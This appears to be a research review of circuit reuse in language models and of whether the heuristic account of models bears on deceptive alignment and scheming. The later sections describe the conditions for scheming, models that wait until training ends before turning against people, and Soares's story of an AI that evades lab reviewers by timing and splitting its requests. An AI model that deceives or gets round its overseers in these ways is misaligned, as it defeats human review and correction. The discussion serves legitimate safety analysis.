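Ablating a circuit of heads and MLP layers hurt other tasks about as much as the circuit's own task. Ablating a circuit of neurons did much more damage to its own task than to other tasks, but the neurons in these circuits varied a lot from one example to the next.

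The circuits depended more on the method used to find them than on the task. At the level of heads and layers, EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, but the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits. Fourteen were MLP layers, half of the model's total, and the other three were attention heads. One head was an attention sink, which gave the marker at the start of the text 7.9 times as much attention as the body of the prompt. The other two attended to the relevant words regardless of the task.

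The ablations may make the circuits look less task-specific than they are. Removing half of a model's MLP layers probably ruins most tasks, and once accuracy is close to zero, removing one circuit can't lower it much more than removing another. Li and Subramani partly dealt with this by also ablating only the components that one task's circuit had and another's lacked. For addition, this removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, it reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

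The objection applies only partly to Merullo and colleagues. They counted only attention heads, so MLP layers can't have inflated the 78%. However, they didn't ablate the shared heads on an unrelated task, so some of those heads may matter for almost any text.

### What an overlap can mean

A high overlap can have different causes. An induction head does the same computation in both circuits that Merullo and colleagues traced, so its presence in both reflects a general mechanism. An MLP layer is much larger, with 8,192 neurons in Llama-3.2-3B. Suppose addition depends on 100 of them and science questions on a different 100. The layer would belong to both circuits, and ablating it would hurt both tasks, even though they share no neurons. An attention sink may matter for every task without doing anything specific to one.

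Smaller units don't solve the problem. If different examples of a task depend on different neurons, no fixed list of neurons describes how the model does the task. This would be expected for addition, since Nikankin and colleagues found that many of the neurons involved respond only to numbers in a certain range. Li and Subramani also tried features from sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activations into a larger number of rarely active parts. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits of these features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

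Li and Subramani accept that the shared components could be reusable operations that help a model generalise. Overlap alone can't show whether they are. Researchers have to change what a component does in one task and check whether the effect matches its role in another, as Merullo and colleagues did.

### Operations that build on one another

Reuse should be easiest to find when tasks share steps by design. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) trained a small model with about 58 million parameters on ten operations on strings of symbols. For example, "copy" returns the string, "echo" returns it with the last symbol doubled, "repeat" writes it twice, "swap" exchanges the first and last symbols, and "shift" moves the first symbol to the end. For each operation, they searched for the smallest set of neuron activations that reproduces the model's output when all other activations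 are replaced with their averages.

Most pairs of circuits overlapped by 0.20–0.30. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift overlapped by 0.36–0.42, while two random circuits of their size would overlap by about 0.09. The table shows how accurately each circuit performed six of the operations. The last row shows the results for the union of two circuits.

| Circuit | Copy | Echo | Repeat | Reverse | Swap | Shift |
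|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 99% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 16% | 1% |
| Echo | 83% | 93% | 0% | 1% | 8% | 0% |
| Repeat | 90% | 6% | 86% | 12% | 21% | 1% |
| Reverse | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% | 1% | 0% |
| Swap | 65% | 0% | 0% | 27% | 94% | 7% |
| Shift | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Repeat and reverse combined | 80% | 78% | 69% | 10% | 4% | 0% |

Circuits that shared neurons couldn't necessarily do the same tasks. The reverse, swap and shift circuits had some of the largest overlaps but did badly on one another's tasks. The echo, repeat and swap circuits could all copy, which suggests that they include something like the copy operation. But the copy circuit never repeated a string correctly, even though repeating a string means copying it twice.

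Mondorf and colleagues also show that tasks with similar answers can make reuse look greater than it is. They scored how closely a circuit's predictions matched those of the full model, with 1 for a perfect match. The copy circuit scored 0.64 on the swap task, because most symbols stay in place in a swap. On the symbols that differ between the two tasks, it scored 0.01.

The combined circuit is the best evidence for reusable parts. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could do the echo task, but their union did it 78% of the time. However, the union reversed strings only 10% of the time. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that adding the second circuit may shift the activations towards an operation the model already knows, rather than assemble a new ability from parts. They also trained the model on these operations and their combinations, which encourages reusable parts more than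 training on ordinary text does.

### The same sum in figures and in words

If a model's performance on a task depends on reused components, it should do better in a new format when it uses the components it relies on in a familiar one. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested this in 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, using 2,000 addition and subtraction problems written in numerals and in English, Spanish and Italian words.

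To find the neurons important for each format, they paired each problem with a version that had the opposite signs, such as "44 + 22 =" and "44 − 22 =". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's preference for its own answer to the first problem over its answer to the second. Because the method uses the model's own answers, it also works where the model is usually wrong. They defined a format's circuit as the top 1% of MLP neurons by estimated contribution.

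| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the circuit for figures | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures: 44 + 22 = | 87.4% | | |
| English: forty-four plus twenty-two equals | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

The overlaps are small but far above the roughly 0.005 expected by chance. An overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the neurons in the English circuit are also in the circuit for figures. Models with more overlap tended to be more accurate, but with only 13 models, this could partly be because better models are better at everything.

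The results for single problems are more convincing, because they compare problems within the same model. De Varda and colleagues calculated how much of the preference for an answer ran through the circuit for figures:

loading of a problem = sum of the estimated effects, on that problem, of the neurons in the circuit for figures

Problems that a model solved had significantly higher loadings than those it got wrong in 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian. If these neurons were only general infrastructure, there would be little reason to expect them to contribute more to right answers than to wrong ones. Models almost always failed on problems with low loadings, but they could still fail on problems with high loadings for other reasons.

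In Llama-3.1-8B, loading predicted whether English problems were solved about as well as the model's uncertainty about the next token did, explaining 11.0% of the variation compared with 11.9%. In Spanish, uncertainty was the better predictor, explaining 20.4% compared with 5.3% for loading. De Varda and colleagues also caution that a model can use the same neurons for two formats without using the same algorithm.

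### English and Chinese

In *The Same but Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave the indirect-object task in English and Chinese to BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model. They recorded how often each head was highly active on 50 examples in each language. These frequencies had a correlation of 0.72 between the two languages, and the heads played nearly the same roles in both.

The researchers included the kind of control that Li and Subramani call for. They compared the English task with an unrelated English task, putting verbs into the past tense, and the correlation was still 0.48. Much of the similarity between the languages may therefore come from heads that are active in any task, so the evidence for a shared circuit is the difference between 0.72 and 0.48.

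They also compared GPT2-small, trained on English, with CPM-distilled, trained on Chinese. The models have the same architecture, and they developed largely similar circuits for the task. Since the two models share no weights, this can't be reuse, and it suggests that training arrives at similar solutions when the same problem occurs in different languages. The circuits differed in some of their heads. Negative mover heads appeared only in the English model, and the Chinese model had a different kind of head that lowers the logit of the repeated name.

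A multilingual model also has parts used mainly for one language. English marks the past tense on the verb and Chinese doesn't, so a sentence that goes from "now I walk" to "yesterday I also" continues with "walked" in English and with the same verb in Chinese. In Qwen2-0.5B-instruct, Zhang and colleagues found heads that copy the verb in both languages, and other heads that promote past-tense forms and are active mainly in English. Ablating the last few MLP layers cut accuracy on the English task from 97.4% to 47.4%. On the Chinese task, the right verb was the model's top prediction on only about 25% of prompts before the ablation, and that share hardly changed.

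### Language-independent features in Claude

All of these circuits come from small or medium-sized open models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. They built a substitute for its MLP layers out of 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which shows how the active features affect one another and the output. They then tested hypotheses from the graph by changing the features' activity in the real model.

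Researchers asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they identified as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 appeared in all three graphs after the researchers removed the less important parts. The languages therefore share more active features than features that drive the answer.

The researchers then changed one part of the task at a time:

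- They replaced the antonym features with synonym features taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym in the right language in all three cases.
- They replaced the features for the size meaning of "small" with features for the temperature meaning of "hot", and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
- They replaced the features that track the language of the text, and the model gave its answer in the other language.

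Lindsey and colleagues note that the antonym and synonym features can be understood as function vectors. In the "salty" test on open models, antonym function vectors from French prompts carried over the language along with the operation, whereas in Claude 3.5 Haiku the two could be changed separately. These findings may be compatible, since a vector summed from the outputs of whole heads can mix an operation and a language that finer features keep separate. However, the swap required setting the synonym features to six times their natural strength, which is far from a normal run of the model. English also had a special position, because the multilingual features often promoted English words more directly than words in other languages.

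The researchers tested whether this went beyond a few prompts by measuring how many features were active both in a paragraph and in its translation. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers. It was also greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for languages with different scripts.

The arithmetic features are also reused across different kinds of text. One feature responds to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, and promotes numbers that end in 5. It was active for 36 + 59, in a table of astronomical measurements, and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. In the citation, the model had to predict the year, 1995, and the feature combined the volume number with a year just before the journal began. Replacing it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction to 1998. The feature covers only one entry of an addition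 table, but the model applies it wherever a text requires that sum.

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't show how the antonym features lead the model from "small" to "large", which seems to happen by changing where heads attend.

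### A format that many circuits can use

Circuits can also share a way of representing information. If an early layer writes "Texas" in a form that many later components can read, the model can use it to name its capital, a neighbouring state or its governor without a separate mechanism for each. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) presents evidence that Anthropic's models have such a format.

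The name comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain does most of its work in specialised parallel processes, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that many of them can read. As an illustration, *A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) contrasts adjusting one's posture, which happens unnoticed, with planning where to go shopping.

The researchers looked for representations that a model is ready to put into words. Their "Jacobian lens" refines the logit lens by first correcting for what the later layers usually do. With h(ℓ, t) for the residual stream after layer ℓ at position t, they calculated how a small change there affects the final layer at the same position and all later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

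J(ℓ) = average of [ change in h(final, t′) / change in h(ℓ, t) ] over positions t, later positions t′ ≥ t, and prompts

Multiplying an activation by J(ℓ) and converting the result into token probabilities gives a list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging over prompts removes effects specific to one context. The J-space is the set of activations that combine a few of these word directions.

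The J-space had several of the properties expected of a shared format. Its vectors connected more broadly than other vectors with the model's weights in both earlier and later layers. It held only a few concepts at a time, and it worked this way only in a band of middle layers. When the researchers suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently and made many simple inferences, but struggled with more complex reasoning. Most of the model's features lie outside the J-space, so the model could use a shared format for some of its computation and many specialised processes elsewhere.

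Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a model uses the same representations to talk about something and to act on it. They trained the model to state certain ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Ablating the new representations from the J-space largely reversed the improvement.

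The lens covers only single-token concepts, and Gurnee and colleagues regard its picture of the workspace as approximate and incomplete. They don't claim that the model reproduces the brain's architecture, since a transformer has no obvious equivalent of the brain's separate processors or of the loops through which the workspace sends information back. Two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory commented on the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026). They had exchanged several rounds of questions with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, and the company's report changed partly in response, so their commentary is not an independent replication.

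## Do these mechanisms refute the heuristic account?

Language models reuse some of their components, so it is tempting to conclude that the heuristic account is wrong. The argument for that conclusion has three premises:

1. A rule that works on arbitrary content and serves many tasks is not narrow.
2. Language models contain such rules.
3. On the strong reading of the heuristic account, every rule in a language model is narrow.

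If all three are true, the strong reading is false.

### Is any one mechanism general in both ways?

Induction heads work on random tokens, which no model can have memorised. But removing these heads reduced few-shot learning only slightly in the larger models Yin and Steinhardt tested, as long as the top FV heads were kept. FV heads are used in dozens of tasks, but mostly tasks about familiar words and facts. A sceptic could accept both results and still deny that any single rule both applies to a broad range of content and is widely used.

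Two earlier findings help to answer the sceptic. In GPT2-Medium, Merullo and colleagues found the same induction heads in the circuits for two different tasks. In Llama3-70B, Yang and colleagues found that the heads that continue patterns such as ABA over randomly chosen words are essentially the FV heads, which carry tasks in few-shot prompts. The second finding comes from one model and one kind of pattern, but the premise that models contain such rules is still probably true, since it needs only one example.

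### What "narrow" means

The premise that such a rule isn't narrow is true if "narrow" means applying to few inputs. But people also call a rule narrow when it does only one simple thing, as an induction head does.

A rule can be general and still be a heuristic in roughly the everyday sense, meaning that it is right only some of the time. An induction head applies the rule "whatever followed this word last time will follow it again" to any text, but the rule often fails in English, which is why models that had just learned to copy had trouble predicting the first "Mrs Potter". So the argument doesn't rule out that every rule in a model is a shortcut.

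The third premise raises the question of who holds the strong reading. Sodium doesn't, and Nikankin and colleagues make their claim only about arithmetic. The more common target is the informal view that a model is "just" a pattern matcher and so can't generalise. That doesn't follow, because some patterns are themselves general.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026) recount the clearest example in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*. A small network was trained on modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. At first it only memorised its examples. After much longer training, it suddenly became accurate on sums it had never seen, because it had replaced the memorised answers with a compact circuit that turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. This shows that training can produce a general algorithm, though the network was tiny and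 learned nothing else.

### A bag with a few general rules in it

A defender of the heuristic account can accept that the strong reading is false and deny that this matters. An induction head is a heuristic under Sodium's definition. Sodium also guesses that a complete explanation of a single prediction might list between a thousand and a million heuristics, so the model would still be a bag of heuristics if a few dozen of them turned out to be general.

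With this reply, the account no longer rules anything out, as Sodium admits. Its remaining claim is that people will be able to understand the decomposition, but a commenter on the post objected that this doesn't follow from the rest of the account. Logic gates are easy to understand, but a computer built from them is not, so a model could consist entirely of simple rules and still be opaque. A defender can answer that nobody needs to understand all the rules at once, and that a list of rules is easier to read than raw weights. That may be right, but it is a claim about how to study models and doesn't predict what they can do.

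The same commenter suggested limits that would make the account testable. For example, each heuristic might depend on fewer than five others, pass on at most 30 bits of information, and have fewer than five uses across the training data. The numbers are arbitrary, but general mechanisms such as FV heads would break a limit on uses, since the same ten heads of GPT-J supplied the vectors for dozens of tasks. A defender could avoid this refutation by dropping the limit, but the account would then survive because it predicts so little.

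A claim about proportions would avoid both problems. If the account held that most of a model's performance depends on narrow rules, a few general heads wouldn't refute it, but other evidence could. Testing it would require removing the narrow rules and measuring how much accuracy the model loses on ordinary text. Most ablations so far, however, cover one family of tasks at a time.

### General in content, in use and in purpose

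"General" has at least three meanings in this debate:

- A mechanism is general in content if it works on any input of the right form, including inputs that never occurred in training.
- It is general in use if many different tasks depend on it.
- It is general in purpose if it can plan towards arbitrary ends, which means that it takes a goal, compares possible steps by where they would lead, and picks the ones that serve the goal.

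| Mechanism | Content | Use | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron for answers from 150 to 180 | One band of numbers | Subtraction | None |
| Induction heads that copy tokens | Any tokens | Any text with repetition | None |
| FV heads | Mostly familiar words and facts | Dozens of short tasks | None found |

The first two kinds of generality don't imply the third, even together. A pocket calculator, for example, works on any numbers and is useful for many kinds of work, but it doesn't plan. Similarly, an induction head can copy any name in any document, but it has no representation of an outcome to aim at. FV heads come closer, because a function vector sets what the model does next. However, the vector for capitals makes a model say "Rome" after "Italy" in one step. The experiments give no evidence that it would also make the model look for another way to find the capital if the first way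 failed.

The third kind doesn't need the first two either. A satnav can plan a route to any address and replan when the driver misses a turn, but it only handles roads.

Planning is also hard to distinguish from a large stock of patterns. Sodium mentions a dispute over Leela, a neural network that plays chess. Some researchers think it looks several moves ahead, while others suspect that it has learned patterns several moves long. Sodium isn't sure which is true and expects heuristics to be able to describe either. Positions unlike any in training would distinguish the two explanations, because the stored patterns should not cover them.

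A language model also writes many tokens, and each can build on the ones before it. Simple rules chained this way might produce planning that no single component performs. So models may be able to plan even though no known mechanism is a planner, but the evidence would have to come from something other than induction heads and function vectors.

### The case of arithmetic

The best evidence for the heuristic account comes from Nikankin and colleagues, who found that models do arithmetic using many neurons with narrow rules. When they removed all the neurons of one type, such as those that respond to an even first number, accuracy on the matching prompts, initially 95%, fell by an average of 29%. Removing neurons whose rules matched a particular prompt reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of other heuristic neurons. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer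 brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined, so they found no sign of an earlier, different method. They also argued that a true algorithm would not make the mistakes that Llama3-8B makes.

Later research has complicated the heuristic account. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposes that three models represent numbers on a helix, a shape that combines a straight line with circles. MLP layers combine the helices for a and b into one for a + b, and later layers turn the result into logits. This would be an algorithm that covers a whole range of numbers.

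Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, then found the same kind of mechanism outside ordinary sums. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. It represents the months in a circle, but it doesn't find the answer by moving six places around that circle.

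The model holds the sum on several circles at once. A circle with period T puts the number n at this angle:

angle = 360° × n / T, ignoring complete turns

| Period | Angle of 14 | Angle of 15 | Angle of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 0° |
| 5 | 288° | 0° | 288° |
| 10 | 144° | 180° | 144° |
| 20 | 252° | 270° | 252° |
| 50 | 100.8° | 108° | 244.8° |
| 100 | 50.4° | 54° | 122.4° |

Only the circles with long periods separate 14 from 34, and only those with short periods clearly separate 14 from 15, so together they identify the number. None of the periods is 12, 7 or 24, which would have suited months, weekdays and hours.

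The causal evidence has three parts:

- Feucht and colleagues copied the representation of the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, and the model answered "February". This worked at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours, and about as often as the model's normal accuracy for months.
- Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, made the model answer 14, or sometimes, oddly, 114. One of these two answers appeared in more than 60% of cases.
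- Only 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that MLP layer, did most of the layer's work. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the layer left it at 86%. The neurons that mattered for months and weekdays were all among the 28, as were all but one of those for hours.

Individually, these neurons look much like the ones Nikankin and colleagues described. One responds when an even number is added to an odd one, and another when both numbers are even. When Feucht and colleagues removed only these two, the model's probabilities shifted towards neighbouring answers with the wrong parity. Nikankin's classification includes remainder-based rules like these, so the two studies seem to describe similar neurons at different levels. Each neuron follows a simple rule, and the outputs of the neurons for one period add up to an arrow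 that points to the correct sum on that period's circle.

Queloz and Beckmann use the term "heuristic exclusion fallacy" for inferring that a model lacks a sound procedure because it relies on heuristics. Their example is how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the answer is near 92, and another works out that it ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The answer will be right as long as the estimate is off by no more than 4, so two imprecise rules give an exact result.

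Narrow parts can therefore make up a general whole, which makes arithmetic a weaker counterexample, but this doesn't show that the opposite view is right. The sums in *Arithmetic in the Wild* used numbers from 1 to 100, and the training data may well contain all 10,000 combinations. Random tokens are a much harder test for induction heads. The paper's experiments also covered only one model and only questions that count forwards. And the step from 14 back to February seems to be less general than the addition. Most errors on questions within one cycle came from answers that had to wrap around to the start of the cycle. When the model got a month question wrong, it had still computed the right sum 63% of the time. The model was also surprisingly bad at explicit modular arithmetic with 7, 12 and 24, so it may simply have learned which sums go with which months.

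*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* examined which neurons matter most in three Llama-3 models when the same arithmetic problem appears in symbols, in Python code and in a word problem. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one format. The shared neurons tended to follow the same type of rule in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format and failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activity from the success into the failure corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. This is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems, because these neurons sit in the layers where the answer emerges, so the copied activity may have carried the answer with it. Still, the neurons seem to follow narrow rules that the models use fairly generally across formats.

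*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds of an answer, across several models and ways of splitting numbers into tokens. This partly addresses Nikankin and colleagues' own caveat that models that read numbers digit by digit might work differently. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) lists further evidence for an algorithm, including heads that pass on carries in models with seven billion parameters, but still describes whether models use an algorithm or heuristics as a long-standing question.

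### A general rule can lose the vote

A model can have a general mechanism that doesn't decide its answer. Queloz and Beckmann describe research on syllogisms in which one circuit in a model correctly detected whether a conclusion followed from its premises, while other mechanisms responded to whether the statements were plausible. The model was therefore less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises, such as "all apples are vegetations", than one with plausible premises. In another study, models failed to balance brackets because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones, and strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

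These cases limit what either side can conclude. A model that fails on unusual inputs may still have a general rule that contributes too little to its output, so the failure doesn't prove that it has only shallow rules. Finding a general circuit also doesn't show that the model will behave as if it always used that circuit.

### Researchers find what they can recognise

Sodium warns that simple heuristics are the easiest mechanisms to find, and the warning applies to most of this evidence. Induction heads are also simple, and they were among the first mechanisms researchers understood. Published research therefore probably overstates how much of a model consists of simple rules, whether narrow or general, and leaves out complicated mechanisms of every kind.

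The methods add their own biases:

- Nikankin and colleagues defined their types of heuristic by looking for patterns that people recognise, and they name this as a limitation. A neuron counted as a match if its behaviour overlapped with the expected pattern by more than 60%.
- They studied neurons one at a time, which tends to produce a list of neuron-sized rules. Feucht and colleagues began with the part of the residual stream that holds the sum and looked for neurons that write to it, which tends to produce a single mechanism.
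- The ranking that picks out FV heads leans towards heads that serve many tasks.
- Several of the studies kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, so they have little to say about what happens when a mechanism runs out.

This doesn't make the findings false, since a head that copies random tokens does so regardless of who looked for it. But neither side can estimate how much of a model is narrow by counting published mechanisms. That estimate requires inputs and components that researchers did not select for being easy to explain.

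### Observations that would favour each reading

Narrow rules and general ones should produce different patterns of error. Shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet, are one example. A shift of 13 is by far the most common on the internet, so a model that relies on rules learned from frequent examples should do best at 13. A model that moves letters along one place at a time and sometimes slips should do best with small shifts. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, it will get a five-letter word right about 95% of the time with a shift of 1 and about 55% of the time with a shift of 12.

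Another commenter on Sodium's post cited tests in which GPT-4 showed both patterns. It was more accurate on small shifts and also had a spike in accuracy at 13, so it seems to have had both a general method and a special rule for the common case. A defender of the heuristic account can reply that "move one letter along" is itself a heuristic, which the model can chain only a limited number of times. The two sides would then disagree only about what to call the model's method.

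| Test | Favours narrow rules | Favours general rules |
|---|---|---|
| Which problems the model gets wrong | Those that are rare in the training data | Those that take more steps |
| Removing a component found on one task | Hurts similar inputs only | Hurts every task that needs the operation, and hurts unrelated tasks much less |
| Content invented in the prompt, such as a calendar with eleven made-up months | The component stops contributing | The component works as before |

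Unrelated tasks matter in the second test because a component that every task needs may just be basic infrastructure, as Li and Subramani found for many MLP layers.

None of these experiments tests the weak reading, in which only the claim about human understanding could be refuted. Suppose researchers listed every rule behind a prediction and confirmed the list with ablations, but people still found the list no easier to follow than the wiring diagram of a computer chip. Sodium would then be wrong about the main practical promise of the account, even if every rule were simple.

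## What do reusable mechanisms imply for deceptive alignment?

People who think deceptive alignment is unlikely often argue that a patchwork of heuristics couldn't hold a hidden goal. Some rules inside language models are general, but that weakens the argument only if general rules help a model meet the requirements for deceptive alignment.

### What deceptive alignment requires

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, introduced the term mesa-optimization. They set conditions that a mesa-optimizer has to meet to be deceptively aligned:

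1. It has a goal that extends beyond the current task and beyond the next change to its weights. Otherwise it gains nothing by waiting.
2. It knows that training is shaping it and has some idea of what behaviour training rewards.
3. It can plan. It has to expect the threat of modification to end one day, and work out that behaving well until then serves its goal.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith sets similar requirements for what he calls a schemer. Its goal must extend beyond the episode, the period over which training scores its behavior. A model whose only goal is a high score on the current episode might cheat, but it has no reason to wait for a later opportunity. The *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* gives seeking influence as an example of a goal that would be enough. A system that seeks influence would do what people want at first, because they would otherwise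 shut it down, and might turn against them once it had enough power.

### The patchwork argument

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) argue against Carlsmith's reason for taking scheming seriously. Carlsmith argues that a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still get high reward, while a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, so training should tend to produce one, other things equal. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. They describe a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Nearly all functions that fit those 992 problems get most of the others wrong, yet the network generalised.

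They also deny that a model has an underlying goal that could be counted. In their view, a model learns "a bunch of contextually-activated heuristics", and people may then describe its behaviour as pursuing a goal. They reject the picture of a "goal slot" separate from a "goal-achieving engine", where changing the goal in the slot immediately directs the engine towards the new one. They think training is unlikely to build this because it's inefficient, since the model would have to keep information that is useless for its current goal in case it became useful for another goal.

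Even an explicit internal objective might not produce scheming. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for many plans for an operation, scores each plan's risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the one with the lowest risk. Even if the system could choose from an enormous number of plans, they expect it to find ones that fool the scorer, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating, rather than start blackmailing the hospital's managers.

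Belrose and Pope also give two arguments against scheming based on network design. First, deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which makes long chains of if-then reasoning hard to implement. Second, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle cue. They put the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

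Rohin Shah starts from a similar view but is much less dismissive. In the post that Sodium quotes, he wrote that systems trained by reinforcement learning look like a "grab bag of heuristics" that correlate well with high reward. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he gave as one reason for optimism that AI systems probably won't divide into an objective and a world model. He has also written that he finds it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems will be optimizers as Hubinger and colleagues define them. But he expects a related problem, in which a system stays capable in new situations but no longer pursues what its developers wanted. These views are compatible because a system could use broad abilities to pursue goals even if no single part of it contains the objective, and it might be harder to predict for that reason.

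### How far general mechanisms weaken it

Function vectors complicate Belrose and Pope's argument because they work a little like a goal slot. The same few heads write the vector whatever the task, later layers act on it, and replacing the antonym vector with the capital-city vector immediately changes the task. Their efficiency argument also fits language models badly. A model trained on all kinds of text meets a different task in almost every document, so information that is useless for one task soon becomes useful for another.

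But the slot holds only a task, which comes from the prompt and disappears when the prompt ends. Function vectors are therefore evidence that a model can separate what to do from how to do it, but not of a lasting goal, awareness of training or planning. The same is true of induction heads.

The patchwork argument has a problem that doesn't depend on either mechanism. On the weak reading of the heuristic account, any high-level behaviour could emerge as systems advance, as Sodium accepts, so that reading can't show that deceptive alignment is unlikely. The strong reading would support that conclusion, but it is probably false. The argument needs a claim in between, such as that the rules governing a model's aims are all narrow, and induction heads and function vectors don't settle whether that is true.

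Researchers also disagree about whether training favours search. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* quotes John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, who argues that a search process with a simple objective encodes behaviour much more compactly than many separate computations for individual situations. Induction heads fit the claim about compactness, because one compact rule replaces a huge number of memorised continuations. However, the rule that training found retrieves information and doesn't search.

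Search may still be necessary for some tasks. For example, two players could take turns adding A or B to a string, with a hash function (a formula that scrambles its input unpredictably) applied to the whole string after each move. The first player wins if the final string begins with a 1 in binary. Heuristics don't help in this game, so a player has to try out possible moves. Few real tasks are this extreme, and a large stock of heuristics may be enough for many of them.

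A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* makes a better objection to the claims about shallow networks. The worry about deceptive alignment concerns powerful systems that can already make and carry out long plans. In such a system, training has overcome whatever made planning unlikely. Evidence that today's known mechanisms don't plan is therefore relevant to when such systems might appear, but much less relevant to what goals they would have.

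### Deception from harmless parts

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies risks from advanced AI, argues that general abilities make deception hard to remove, a problem he calls "deep deceptiveness". In his view, an AI deceives people because deception really would serve its objectives and a general problem-solver is good at finding and using such facts, not because its thoughts have some deceptive property.

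He illustrates this with a story about an AI that sends experiments to a biology lab. The AI's developers have trained it so that any thought resembling deception shuts down.

1. The AI checks a long list of instructions for problems and notices that long lists cause delays. The delays come from people reviewing the instructions, but the AI can't think about avoiding review.
2. One line of thought looks for the cause of the delays and keeps stopping, because its next steps resemble deception.
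3. A monitoring process notices the interruptions and applies a trick that has worked elsewhere, which is to translate a hard problem into an abstract one.
4. The AI turns the lab and its staff into a graph of points and connections, and searches the graph for a solution.
5. The solution is to wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen or so small requests first. The AI has found a way round the reviewers without a single thought that its training would have recognised as deceptive.

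Each trick is useful for honest work, so training the AI not to look at problems from a new angle would cripple it. A ban on deceptive plans in one form may also not apply to the same plan in another. Soares calls the story fanciful and doesn't expect real systems to fail in exactly this way. He thinks developers could in principle solve the problem either by ensuring that deceiving them doesn't serve any of the AI's objectives, or by understanding the AI's thinking well enough to catch the dangerous combinations.

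Induction heads and function vectors retrieve text and select tasks, which involves no objective and no search. That doesn't rule them out as early signs of this problem, because Soares's argument requires the whole system, not any single part, to have an objective, notice obstacles and look for ways round them. The research on reusable mechanisms bears on only one step of the argument, whether general parts recombine in new ways, and the evidence on that is mixed. Adding function vectors worked well in Llama 2 70B for picking an item and then transforming it, but combining the repeat and reverse circuits in a small model produced a circuit that rarely reversed anything.

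Soares also warns readers not to equate his "deception" with the "deceptive" in deceptive alignment. The AI in his story wants to get its experiments done and isn't waiting for training to end. His argument therefore makes deception by capable systems more plausible without showing that they would have hidden long-term goals.

The two views lead to different expectations about monitoring. Sodium thinks it is reasonable to assume that a model would use different heuristics when deceiving than when being honest, even if its output looked the same, so researchers would have something to detect. In Soares's story, a detector trained on familiar examples of deception fails because the model has changed how it represents the problem.

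### In-context learning as an inner optimizer

Some researchers have found what they describe as optimization inside transformers, which sounds like evidence for mesa-optimizers. The best-known example is *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald et al., 2023). Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error. The paper shows that an attention layer can do the equivalent of one such step on the examples in its prompt.

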